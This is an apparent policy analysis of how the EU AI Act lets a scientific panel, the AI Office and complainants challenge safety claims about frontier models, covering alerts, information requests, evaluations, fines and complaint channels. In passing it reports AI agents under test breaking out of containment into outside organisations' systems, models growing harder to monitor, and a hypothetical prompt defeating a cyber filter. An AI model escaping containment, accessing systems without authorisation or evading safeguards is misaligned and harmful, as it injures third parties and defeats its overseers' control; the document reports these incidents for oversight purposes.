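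The Commission's original draft required a qualified majority of the panel to issue an alert. Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) objected that this was unnecessary, because an alert does not automatically lead to designation, and warned of deadlock and slow deliberation while AI developed quickly. The final regulation requires only a simple majority. In its recitals, the Commission justifies having a vote at all by the possible implications of an alert for the provider.

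The panel sends the finished alert through a secure interface, which it can also use to correct, modify, withdraw or close the alert. The AI Office must then evaluate the alert and decide whether to launch measures, which range from demanding documents and testing the model to restricting it. Before launching any measures, the office must inform the member states through the AI Board. The Secretariat must also appoint a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise on the measures. If the office decides not to take any measures, it closes the alert.

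The AI Office can postpone its two-week deadline by demanding more information at any time before it decides. The deadline runs from receipt of a complete alert, and after such a demand the alert counts as incomplete until the panel supplies the information. The regulation doesn't limit how often the office can do this, although a clear, well-documented alert would give it less excuse.

### What "may" means for the panel

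Under Article 90, the Commission "may exercise" its powers after an alert. The Implementing Regulation adds a duty to evaluate the alert and reach a decision. The panel can therefore force the AI Office to consider a warning, but not to open an investigation.

The Act's lawmakers seem to have expected alerts to lead routinely to investigations. *Recital 163*, in the European Commission's edition, describes alerts as triggering "follow-ups, such as investigations". A recital helps readers interpret a law but creates no duty by itself, so the panel could cite it when arguing with the office but could not rely on it to require an investigation.

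The regulation doesn't require the AI Office to give reasons for closing an alert. This is odd, because the office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for a provider's documents or a national authority's request for the panel's help. The office must also report regularly to the Board on document requests, but it has to inform the Board about an alert only if it is going to act, so it could close one without the member states ever hearing of it.

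The public might not hear of an alert. The Secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, apart from confidential material, but alerts are not on the list of documents for publication. The Future of Life Institute had asked the Commission to publish alerts without identifying the model or provider, along with a summary of the AI Office's decision on each one. The final text includes neither proposal.

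A panel that disagreed with a closure would have few options. The regulation provides no appeal, though it doesn't prevent the panel from sending a second alert with better evidence. Members could speak to the press, but they have signed confidentiality declarations and would have to rely on public material. It's unclear whether they could reveal that the alert existed.

The Commission can use its powers without an alert. If the AI Office already shares the panel's concern, it can act, and the panel can help informally. A formal alert therefore adds most when the office has missed a risk or does not take it seriously. In the second case, the panel is asking the office to reconsider its judgement.

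An alert would still have some influence if the AI Office ignored it. At least 31 experts would have put a warning about a specific model on record, and officials would find it hard to explain why they ignored it if the model later caused serious harm. The panel can also influence a developer directly, because the Code's duty to consider relevant information from the panel applies whatever the AI Office does with the alert.

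### Where the evidence comes from

Members of the panel can use published research, system cards and their own tests, all of which are open to any competent outsider. The panel can't order a provider to hand over anything, so its members have to go through the Commission to get confidential material, including the full Model Report.

A request of this kind starts with the rapporteur and needs the support of a third of the panel. The rapporteur must show that a refusal would prevent the panel from completing the task, and that the request covers no more than the task requires. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If so, the Commission can send the provider a formal request for information, and the AI Office can share the answers with the panel.

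The panel can make such a request for an alert, but members who begin an alert on their own initiative may not be able to, because only a rapporteur can ask for documents and the members can't appoint one themselves. Under the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025), the Secretariat decides on the appointment for alerts in consultation with the panel's Chair. The AI Office runs the Secretariat jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The office therefore has a say both in whether anyone may ask for documents and in whether the request succeeds.

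The low standard of proof could also weaken a request for confidential documents. If the panel needs only a reason to suspect a risk, the office could reply that public evidence is enough. The office does not appear to have made this argument, but the wording of the regulation would support it.

Even if a request succeeds, only the rapporteur and the two contributors may read the provider's answers, for a limited time and after the rapporteur has explained how they will keep the material secure. The other 57 members would then have to vote on an alert without seeing some of the evidence behind it. This protects trade secrets well, but a confidential document may do less to win the vote than a public experiment that any member can repeat.

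Outside researchers have no formal procedure for submitting evidence to the panel. The regulation allows hearings with stakeholders, including to gather evidence for an alert. But the Secretariat publishes each hearing's participants and conclusions, so a hearing would suit a published study better than an unpatched flaw or a tip from someone who needs to stay anonymous. The Future of Life Institute wanted the panel to consult civil society, academia and industry whenever it prepared an alert, but the Commission left consultation optional.

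A researcher can also write to a member directly. Members may not seek or take instructions from anyone, but the rules don't stop them from reading evidence that someone sends them.

Suppose, for example, that a researcher's prompt gets past a cyber filter in 140 of 200 attempts. The researcher sends the results to a panel member who works on cyber risk, who repeats the test with similar results and drafts an alert with a few colleagues. They could first request the developer's Model Report to find out what margin of error it allowed for. If the AI Office took the full two weeks over that request and another two over the alert, the process would take four weeks, plus the time the provider needs to answer and the panel needs to vote.

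The researcher would probably do better to send the alert straight away and suggest that the AI Office compare the results with the Model Report, which the office should already have. A 70% success rate in a repeated test seems like a reason to suspect a problem. Whether it amounts to a concrete risk at Union level depends on what the model outputs when the filter fails and how many people can access the model. The researcher would have no right to be told what the panel or the office decided.

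### Who sits on the panel

The Commission accepted applications to the panel from 16 June to 14 September 2025. Candidates needed a PhD or equivalent experience and independence from AI providers, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). They also had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas, including model evaluation, cyber offence, the measurement of training compute, and risk assessment methods such as safety cases (structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe).

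At least four-fifths of the panel's members must come from an EU country, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. Each of these countries gets at least one member if it has a suitable candidate, and none can have more than three. Zenner (2025), an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, wrote in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that member states had pressed the Commission into accepting these quotas. Zenner doubted that the smallest countries could each supply an expert on the most advanced models, and wanted the Commission to choose on expertise alone.

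The quotas shaped the panel's membership. By the nationalities on the European Commission's list, 49 of the 60 members count towards the four-fifths quota, one more than the minimum, and every EU member state has at least one national on the panel. The other 11 include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. Bengio and another member, Matthias Samwald, helped write the Code of Practice, so the panel has people who know in detail what a Model Report should contain. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair.

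Members can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one during their two-year term if the relationship could affect their independence. Past ties don't automatically exclude applicants, but they must declare them. On the Commission's form, applicants list jobs, consultancy, advisory roles and research funding from the previous five years, including money that went to their institution. They must also declare patents, public positions, any current investment of more than 10,000 euros in a company with an interest in the panel's work, and relevant interests of their spouse, children and parents.

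The Commission then decides whether a declared interest amounts to a conflict. If it does, the Commission can reject the candidate or appoint them with restrictions, such as exclusion from certain meetings or votes. The declarations are public, so a provider facing an alert can check the interests of the experts who might have voted for it. Critics who think the panel is too close to the industry can check them too.

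Strict rules on industry ties would make it harder to recruit leading experts. Zenner argues that the best people in the field often have some contact with AI companies, through research grants, policy work or contracts to test models for weaknesses. In Zenner's view, this is acceptable if enough members have no such ties and the group as a whole is impartial. That seems right for most of the panel's advice, but ties are a bigger problem for an alert about a particular provider, because every member who has to abstain makes a majority harder to reach.

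Panel members are less independent of the AI Office than of the companies. The office's staff help run the Secretariat, which manages conflicts of interest and must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The Commission appoints the Chair on the panel's recommendation, and the office can dismiss a member who breaks the independence rules. Article 68 bars members from taking instructions, and there is no evidence that the office has tried to give any. Still, a panel that wanted to criticise the office for inaction would have to rely on the office for administrative support.

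### The record up to December 2026

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission had planned to rely on alerts during the year before its full powers took effect. The Commission believed that, from August 2025, the AI Office could act on alerts even though the office had few formal tools. Article 68, which includes alerts among the panel's tasks, already applied, although Article 90 did not.

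The plan failed because there was no panel. The Commission did not appoint the members until 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), more than eight months after applications closed. By then, ten of the twelve months that the panel was supposed to cover had passed.

The panel's first publicly reported work on a specific safety problem began with a special meeting on 9 October 2026 with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President responsible for technology. They discussed incidents in which developers lost control of models, the difficulty of monitoring models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems. The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about loss-of-control incidents.

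The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a similarly named United Nations body that Bengio co-chairs, had already published its view. According to its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), it released a brief on 21 September about a breach in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN panel can publish its conclusions as it likes, but it has no equivalent of the EU panel's qualified alert.

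In November, the EU panel was still working out its priorities. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the panel's chair and vice-chair met the AI Board and the Advisory Forum, which represents industry and civil society, to discuss how they might work together. The panel held its second regular meeting, and its first in person, on 23 November. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office briefed members on its first enforcement actions, and members discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

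Neither the Commission's account of that meeting, published on 25 November, nor its page about the panel mentions a qualified alert. No report of one had appeared elsewhere by 6 December 2026. The panel could have sent one confidentially, since nobody has to publish alerts, but that seems unlikely so soon after it began to plan its work. It also had less need of an alert in the autumn because the AI Office was already putting the panel's questions to the companies.

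### Weighing the design

The panel's main advantage is expertise. Few people outside the companies can judge whether a flaw in a frontier model is dangerous or merely odd, and the AI Office is too small to employ specialists in every relevant field. An alert has the support of a majority of the panel's 60 experts, which should make it far more useful than many separate complaints about the same model.

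The design also protects providers from poorly supported accusations. No panel member can send an alert alone, and the provider's name does not have to become public. Providers need this protection because the panel can send an alert without hearing their side first, and a published warning could hurt a company even if it later proved wrong.

The AI Office's discretion over whether to investigate an alert makes sense because the panel needs only a suspicion to issue one. Some alerts will be mistaken, and a duty to investigate every one would use up staff that the office can hardly spare. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement even before the panel's special meeting. Such a duty would probably also lead to pressure for a higher standard of proof, which would make alerts slower and rarer.

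The late appointment did damage in the first year, and another delay could do the same when the members' two-year terms end around June 2028. The Commission can renew the current members, but it took almost a year to fill the panel the first time, so if it wants new ones it should open applications by mid-2027.

The panel's dependence on the Commission for evidence is a more lasting problem. In November, Uuk reported on an open letter from The Future Society and other groups, which pointed out that the most demanding duties on AI companies depend on what the companies themselves declare. The groups asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as compute use and test results. The panel knows enough to help, but it can't check a confidential claim unless the AI Office lets it see the evidence. Cooperation has worked so far on a subject the office already wanted to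 pursue, so outsiders can't yet tell how the office would treat a request it found inconvenient.

The lack of any duty to explain why an alert was closed is harder to defend than the discretion itself. If explanations were published, as the Future of Life Institute proposed, readers could often guess which company an anonymous alert concerned, because only a few make the most capable models. Published details might also help attackers if the flaw could still be exploited. Giving the panel reasons in private would avoid both problems, since its members are already bound to secrecy. The AI Office could start doing this without changing the law.

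## What the Commission can do once a claim is in doubt

When an alert, a complaint or a researcher's email gives the AI Office reason to doubt a safety claim, the AI Act lets the Commission question the provider and test the model to find out whether the doubt is justified. If it finds a problem, it can tell the provider to fix, restrict or withdraw the model, and can impose a fine. By early December 2026, it had publicly used only its power to ask questions.

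The Commission's powers are in Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act. The AI Office talks to providers and evaluates models, while the Commission makes the formal requests and decisions. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), dated 20 July, sets out much of the procedure. The Commission consulted on a draft from 12 March to 9 April, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The final version entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers did, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

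| Step | When the Commission can take it | What the provider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | Before it requests information, model access or measures; always optional | Explain its tests and safeguards, or offer commitments |
| Request for information (Article 91) | When it needs the information to assess compliance, or the scientific panel has justified a request | Answer, directly or through lawyers, or ask for more time |
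| Evaluation (Article 92) | When earlier answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk at Union level | Object to an outside expert, or challenge a demand for access in court |
| Measures (Article 93) | When "necessary and appropriate", with an extra condition for safety fixes | Comment on the planned measure, offer commitments, or go to court |
| Interim measures (2026 regulation) | In urgent cases, if there appears to be an infringement | Go to court |
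| Fine (Article 101) | After an intentional or negligent breach | Read the file, reply in writing, or go to court |

The Commission doesn't have to take these steps in order. It can skip the dialogue, and it can fine a provider for breaking the Act without first requesting any measures.

### Questions to the provider

Under *Article 91* (European Commission edition), the Commission can ask for the documents the Act requires a provider to write, and for any other information it needs to assess compliance. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify what it wants and set a deadline, though the Act doesn't say how long that must be. A provider that needs longer can apply for an extension, with reasons, before the deadline. Its lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for anything false or missing.

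Mätzler reports that the Commission called its first requests, in August 2026, "Simple request for information". EU competition law and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also use this term. Under those laws, a company may leave a simple request unanswered but risks a fine if it gives a false or misleading answer. If the Commission repeats the request as a binding decision, the company also risks a fine for not answering.

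The AI Act is unclear on whether the Commission can fine a provider for not answering a first request for information. Article 91 mentions only requests, and Article 101 lists failure to comply with one among the grounds for a fine. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, read these provisions literally and reported that refusing a request is finable on its own. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, however, reports that the Commission must send a second request before it can fine a provider for not answering. Article 91 gives Euractiv's reading some support, because it requires each request to warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information but not of fines for not answering.

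The title of the August letters suggests that the Commission has adopted the two-step reading. If so, a provider that answers only some of the questions is in a worse position than one that answers none, because the Commission can fine it immediately for an incomplete answer. Silence would still be a poor strategy, because it makes a binding request more likely and gives the AI Office grounds to evaluate the model.

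Article 101 sets a single maximum fine for model providers, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It applies to false or missing answers as well as to breaches of the Act's other rules on models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% or 7.5 million euros for providers that ignore requests or refuse access, while a Reuters report published by Dunya News, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), puts the maximum at 7%. Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* lists both percentages under a different part of the Act, 1% for misleading information and 7% for prohibited uses of AI.

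### Access to the model

*Article 92*, in the European Commission's edition, allows the AI Office to evaluate a model on two grounds. The office can check whether the provider complies with the Act if the answers it received under Article 91 are insufficient. It can also investigate a systemic risk at Union level, even if it hasn't asked for documents first. The article mentions a qualified alert as a particular reason for such an investigation but doesn't require one, so convincing evidence from a researcher or a company could be enough. In either case, the office must consult the AI Board but doesn't need its consent.

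For an evaluation, the Commission can request access through an API (an interface that lets software send prompts to a model and receive its answers) or through other technical means, including source code. The 2026 regulation adds access to the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have.

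Employee-level access matters because a public product usually combines a model with filters and monitoring. Someone testing the product may see it refuse a dangerous request without learning whether the model could have fulfilled it. If the company's staff can run the model without its filters, the Commission can ask to do so too. It could then separately test the model's capabilities and how well the safeguards contain them, both of which a Model Report also has to cover.

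The regulation also limits a provider's ability to hamper a test. The Commission can set minimum requirements for the speed and volume of access, and the provider may not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity. Otherwise the provider could see the test prompts and might train its next model or adjust its filters to handle them.

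The Commission must request access by formal decision, so the request is binding from the start. Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)* lists failure to provide access for an evaluation among the grounds for fines.

### Orders, commitments and urgent cases

*Article 93*, in the European Commission's edition, lists what the Commission can request from a provider. The Commission can ask the provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU. It can also ask the provider to take measures to mitigate a risk, or to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. These are all requests under the Act, but a provider that ignores one risks a fine.

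This list does not fit safety claims well, because its clause on compliance leaves out Article 55, which contains the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk. To request a safety fix, the Commission must use the clause on mitigation, which applies only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at Union level. The clause on restriction and withdrawal has no such condition, so on a literal reading the Commission could tell a provider to withdraw a model without an evaluation, but could not tell it to strengthen the model's filter without one.

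A court would probably want strong evidence before accepting that a withdrawal was proportionate, so the Commission is likely to evaluate a model before making any serious demand about its safety. The AI Office can still ask informally for a better filter, and a provider may well agree in order to avoid the evaluation.

The provider of a systemic-risk model can also offer mitigation commitments during a structured dialogue about measures. The Commission can then make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can resolve an investigation without a formal finding that they broke the rules. This could benefit the public by making the model safer sooner, but it's less satisfying for the person who challenged the claim, because the Commission may never decide whether the claim was false.

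The Commission can reopen closed proceedings if the provider breaks its commitments, if the measures don't work, if the decision to close rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. A researcher who finds that a promised safeguard still fails would therefore have a reason to write to the AI Office again.

The 2026 regulation also lets the Commission impose interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market. It can do so if a breach appears likely on first examination (a prima facie finding of an infringement) and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It can act before it opens formal proceedings.

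Articles 91 to 93 don't mention interim measures. The Commission adopted the regulation under provisions of the Act that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines. A provider could argue that a power to block a product goes beyond such arrangements. No court appears to have considered the point. The Commission might prefer to avoid the dispute by restricting a model under Article 93, but that could take longer.

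### How large a fine, and for how long

The limit of 3% of turnover exceeds the fixed sum of 15 million euros once a company's turnover passes 500 million euros. A provider with a turnover of 20 billion euros could be fined up to 600 million euros. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than 9 billion euros.

The Commission can fine a provider only if it shows that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. A provider whose honest estimate later proves wrong won't necessarily be fined, but one that published the estimate without doing the tests it described would have a much weaker defence. According to *Article 101*, as published by the European Commission, the amount of the fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. The Commission must also consider binding commitments and commitments made under a code of practice. These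 could help a signatory of the Code of Practice, but probably not much if it had promised a specific test and skipped it.

The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct continues, the five years begin when it stops. Each request for information, request for access or invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court. If a provider gave the AI Office a false test result in September 2026 and an employee revealed it in 2030, the Commission could still impose a fine, even though the model would probably have been off the market for years.

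### The provider's rights of defence

Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which covers product safety checks. The authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company what remedies it has. It must normally give the company at least ten working days to comment before acting, but in urgent cases it can hear the company afterwards.

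Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, though a dispute about dozens of model evaluations would probably need more. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, with evidence in annexes, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late.

After receiving the findings, the provider can also ask to see the Commission's file. It gets the documents that the findings mention, with confidential passages removed. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file without redactions, but they may not share confidential material with the provider. The Commission does not disclose its own internal documents or those of the scientific panel.

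Under the European Commission's regulation, anyone who voluntarily gives the Commission documents for fine proceedings agrees that the provider may get access to them under these rules. They can ask for parts to be kept confidential, but may have to justify each request and supply an edited version. If they don't, the Commission may assume that nothing in the documents is confidential. A source who fears exposure should therefore leave identifying details out from the start.

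A provider can challenge the Commission's decisions before the EU courts. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms that this applies to all decisions under the Act, which would include a decision demanding access to a model. A simple request for information is probably not open to challenge, because the provider doesn't have to answer it. The Court of Justice has "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so it can replace the Commission's judgement with its own and cancel, reduce or increase the amount. Going to court doesn't automatically suspend a decision, so the provider has to ask the judges to suspend it.

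Challengers have few comparable rights. If a downstream provider's complaint started the proceedings, the Commission must let that provider give its views before closing them. The regulation gives no such opportunity to a researcher, a watchdog group or an employee whose evidence started the case.

### The requests of August 2026

The Commission wanted access to models before it had the power to compel it. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI voluntarily gave the Commission access to a new model, as IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported. Officials were also concerned about Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said the Commission would make sure to receive access to Mythos "if needed" once its enforcement powers began. There is no public sign that the Commission has since used Article 92 to get that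 access.

The Commission sent the first formal requests on 24 August. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Reports differ on what the Commission asked. Reuters described the Commission as asking more than 30 companies about safety and security, and raising copyright and transparency later. Euractiv, which interviewed Executive Vice-President Virkkunen that week, reported that the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright, and that only some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety.

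Euractiv's version fits better with Mätzler's account, in which providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had left out some providers because it had already been in close dialogue with them. The AI Office may therefore have been interested in a company even if it sent no request, and a request doesn't show that the office suspected wrongdoing.

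The safety questions covered how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, including with physical security. The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, how they respond to safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

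Some of these questions cover what a challenger would want to know. A developer that ignored a researcher's warning, for example, would now have to explain to the Commission how it handles such warnings. But the answers are the developer's own descriptions of its practices. Unless the Commission checks them, it only has more detailed claims, though the developer can be penalized for lying.

The Commission has not named the companies it contacted, though Virkkunen confirmed that Chinese developers were among them. On 9 October she told Reuters that the Commission was assessing the replies. No findings appear to have followed by early December.

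### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The autumn requests began with a narrower concern about security breaches in July. AI agents under test at OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 31 July, Commission officials said they were in talks with both developers (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Both companies voluntarily handed over documents. Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. By 9 October, the German news agency dpa-AFX had reported the Commission's demand in *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

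The Commission then asked the companies further questions, which Uuk reported on 24 November. It requested all instances in which models had breached containment, meaning the restricted environments where developers test them. It asked whether any of these breaches had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and their safety and security practices as a result. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

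The question about risk assessments is probably the most useful for testing a safety claim. Under the Code of Practice, a serious incident can oblige a signatory to update its Model Report. If a company tells the Commission that an escape changed its view of a model's risks, but its Model Report still contains the old justification, the AI Office has found a discrepancy without testing the model. If the company says nothing changed, the office can ask it to explain why.

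Either company could argue that the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model doesn't cover models under test. Constantin reports that lawyers have already raised this objection. Virkkunen has told Reuters that the legislation covers a model's entire life cycle. The 2026 regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market as an interim measure, which suggests that the Commission expects to act before release in some cases, but a regulation of this kind can't widen the Act's definition.

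The Commission does not appear to have opened formal proceedings of the kind that can lead to a fine, although press reports called the inquiry an investigation. By early December it had not published either company's answers, and there was no public record of a model evaluation under Article 92, a requested measure, a binding commitment, an interim measure or a fine. The November open letter from The Future Society and other groups also urged the EU to follow its questions with the rest of its powers, from evaluations to removal from the market and fines.

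Four months is a short time for any of these to happen. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, whose duties for the largest platforms began to apply in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but none of its early cases produced a fine in the first year. A first model evaluation could reasonably come sooner than a fine, since the Commission can start one without finding that anyone broke the law.

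### Who would run the tests

The unit that would carry out evaluations had 36 staff in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office's safety unit had about 40 people by late September, according to the New York Times, as reported by Uuk. The people who wrote the Code's safety chapter had wanted 100. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

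Not all of these people can run tests, because some have to read Model Reports, deal with incidents, and write requests that will survive a court challenge. The office's lead scientific adviser can help choose and design evaluations, but one person doesn't provide the many hours of specialist work needed to evaluate, say, biological risk.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf. It can choose members of the scientific panel directly, draw on a standing list of people who have answered a public call, or hire evaluators through ordinary procurement. The experts must keep what they learn confidential and have adequate information security, a serious requirement for anyone handling the weights of a frontier model.

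Independent experts will be hard to find. The Commission has to consider any contract an expert has had with an AI provider in at least the previous 12 months, including providers other than the one under evaluation. As with the scientific panel, this affects many of the best-qualified people. A past contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, but the provider can object, and the Commission can end the appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert isn't independent. Christoph considers qualified independent evaluators even scarcer than the office's own staff.

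The office probably has enough people to evaluate one or two models thoroughly if it picks its cases well. It couldn't routinely check the claims of every provider of a systemic-risk model, especially since each may release several models a year.

### Which claims the Commission can test

On paper, the Commission can do much more than read documents. In the example of the researcher whose prompt got past a cyber filter in 140 of 200 attempts, the developer might reply that the outputs were harmless and that its account monitoring would have caught a real attacker.

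The AI Office could repeat the 200 requests through an ordinary customer account, without using any formal power. Under Article 91, it could then ask the developer for records showing how many suspicious accounts its monitoring had flagged, and how quickly. With access under Article 92, it could run the model without the filter, ask cyber experts to judge whether the results would help an attacker, and measure how much protection the filter adds.

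Testing the monitoring would be harder, because a developer that knows which account belongs to the evaluators can watch that account more closely than any other. The office would learn more by running an unannounced test through an ordinary account, with the developer's logging left on, and then requesting whatever the monitoring had recorded. A developer that had overstated its monitoring would have to admit the failure or risk a fine for a false answer.

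Tests of this kind can contradict a claim about what a model can do or how well a safeguard works, but they can't settle whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which the Code leaves largely to the developer to judge.

Claims about a company's own conduct are harder to check. A developer may state that its staff followed the safety framework, that a senior committee considered a warning before release, or that nobody outside a small team could reach the model's weights. The Commission can ask for minutes, logs and access records, and it can inspect the hosting systems as part of an evaluation. But Articles 91 to 93 don't give it the power to search a company's offices or interview its staff, although it has both powers under the Digital Services Act. If the records are incomplete or someone has rewritten them, the Commission may need an employee to reveal this.

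## Complaints and whistleblower reports to the AI Office

An employee who knows that a developer has rewritten its records can report this anonymously to the AI Office. A company that builds products on the developer's model can file a formal complaint about the model. Anyone else can complain only about AI products, so most independent researchers and watchdog groups have no formal way to contest a developer's claims about a model's risks.

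The AI Office has opened a separate tool for each of these groups. The European Commission announced all of them in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), shortly before its enforcement powers took effect.

| | Whistleblower tool | Downstream providers' channel | Complaint tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | 24 November 2025 | 31 July 2026 | By 31 July 2026; exact date not published |
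| Who may use it | People with a professional connection to the provider | Companies that build AI systems on a general-purpose model | Any person or organisation |
| What it covers | Models, and AI systems that the AI Office supervises | Models only | AI systems that the AI Office supervises |
| Anonymous | Yes, if the sender wishes | No | No |
| What the sender hears | Confirmation, a decision on whether the AI Office is competent, and feedback within three to six months | A reference number, and a notice if the complaint is ineligible | A reference number, and a notice if the complaint is outside the AI Office's remit |

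Anonymous insiders are promised feedback on what the AI Office did, but companies that file complaints under their own names are not.

### Companies that build on a model

Article 89(2) of the AI Act gives downstream providers the right to complain that a model's provider has broken the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 89*, the complaint must be "duly reasoned" and contain at least:

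- the point of contact of the model's provider;
- the relevant facts, the provisions concerned, and the reason why the downstream provider believes there was a breach;
- any other information the downstream provider considers relevant, including information it gathered itself.

The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) also requires the company to explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider, sign a form and email it to the AI Office. The company can write in any official EU language, and the Commission encourages it to attach evidence. The channel accepts complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which include the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk, so a downstream provider can use it to challenge a safety claim directly.

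Suppose a European company sells a coding assistant built on the model whose cyber filter the researcher defeated in 140 of 200 attempts. The company repeats the test on its own product and gets similar results. In a complaint, it could cite Article 55, attach the test records, quote the developer's published statement about the filter, and argue that a developer whose filter fails this often has not mitigated the risk. It could do this without having seen the Model Report.

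A downstream provider might still not complain, because it depends on the developer and the risk of a cyberattack falls mostly on other people. It has a stronger commercial interest in the documentation that Article 53 entitles it to. The developer may also learn who complained when it gets access to the file, despite the Commission's promise of confidentiality. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the Commission keeps personal data from these complaints for ten years after it closes the file.

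A researcher or watchdog group that released a small free tool built on the model could argue that it qualifies to complain as a downstream provider. The Act defines a downstream provider as the provider of an AI system that integrates a model, and someone who offers a system free of charge can be a provider. The AI Office might regard such a release as an artificial way around the rule, and the researcher or group would take on the Act's duties for providers of AI systems. Nobody appears to have tried this publicly.

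Article 89 sets no deadline for answering a complaint, and the complainant's right to comment before the Commission closes proceedings has no effect if the Commission never opens any.

### Everyone else

Article 85 appears to provide a much broader right to complain. Any person or organisation with grounds to consider that someone has infringed the Act may complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products meet EU rules, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. The authority must take complaints into account in its work and handle them under its own procedures.

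A complaint to a national authority achieves little when it is about a model. Article 88, as reproduced in the online edition *EU AI Act*, gives the Commission exclusive powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. A national authority can ask the Commission to use those powers, but only where this is necessary and proportionate to help the authority with its own tasks. An authority would struggle to connect a complaint about an overstated claim in a Model Report to those tasks. It would have a better case if the same flaw made a product on its own market non-compliant.

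Authorities have stronger powers to investigate a complaint about a product. National authorities can demand a provider's documents, data sets and source code, as the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* explains. But the AI Office has taken over their role for AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, such as a chatbot from a frontier developer. It has also taken over for systems built into the very large online platforms or search engines that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act. There are some exceptions, mainly for systems in regulated products and other sensitive fields.

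The complaint tool covers these two kinds of system. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page asks for the country where the incident occurred and a detailed description of the alleged infringement. The AI Office may pass a complaint on to a national authority if the sender agrees. But the page expressly excludes complaints about infringements of Articles 53 to 55. The researcher could use the tool to complain about the developer's chatbot, but not to argue that the developer failed to deal with the model's systemic risks.

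The Commission has the better argument on this exclusion. If anyone could complain about a model under Article 85, lawmakers would have had little reason to give downstream providers a separate right in Article 89. *Recital 162*, which explains the purpose of that right, mentions only downstream providers as complainants. A watchdog group could still dispute the exclusion, because Article 85 refers to infringements of the Act in general and the AI Office is the only authority that could be "relevant" to a breach of the model rules.

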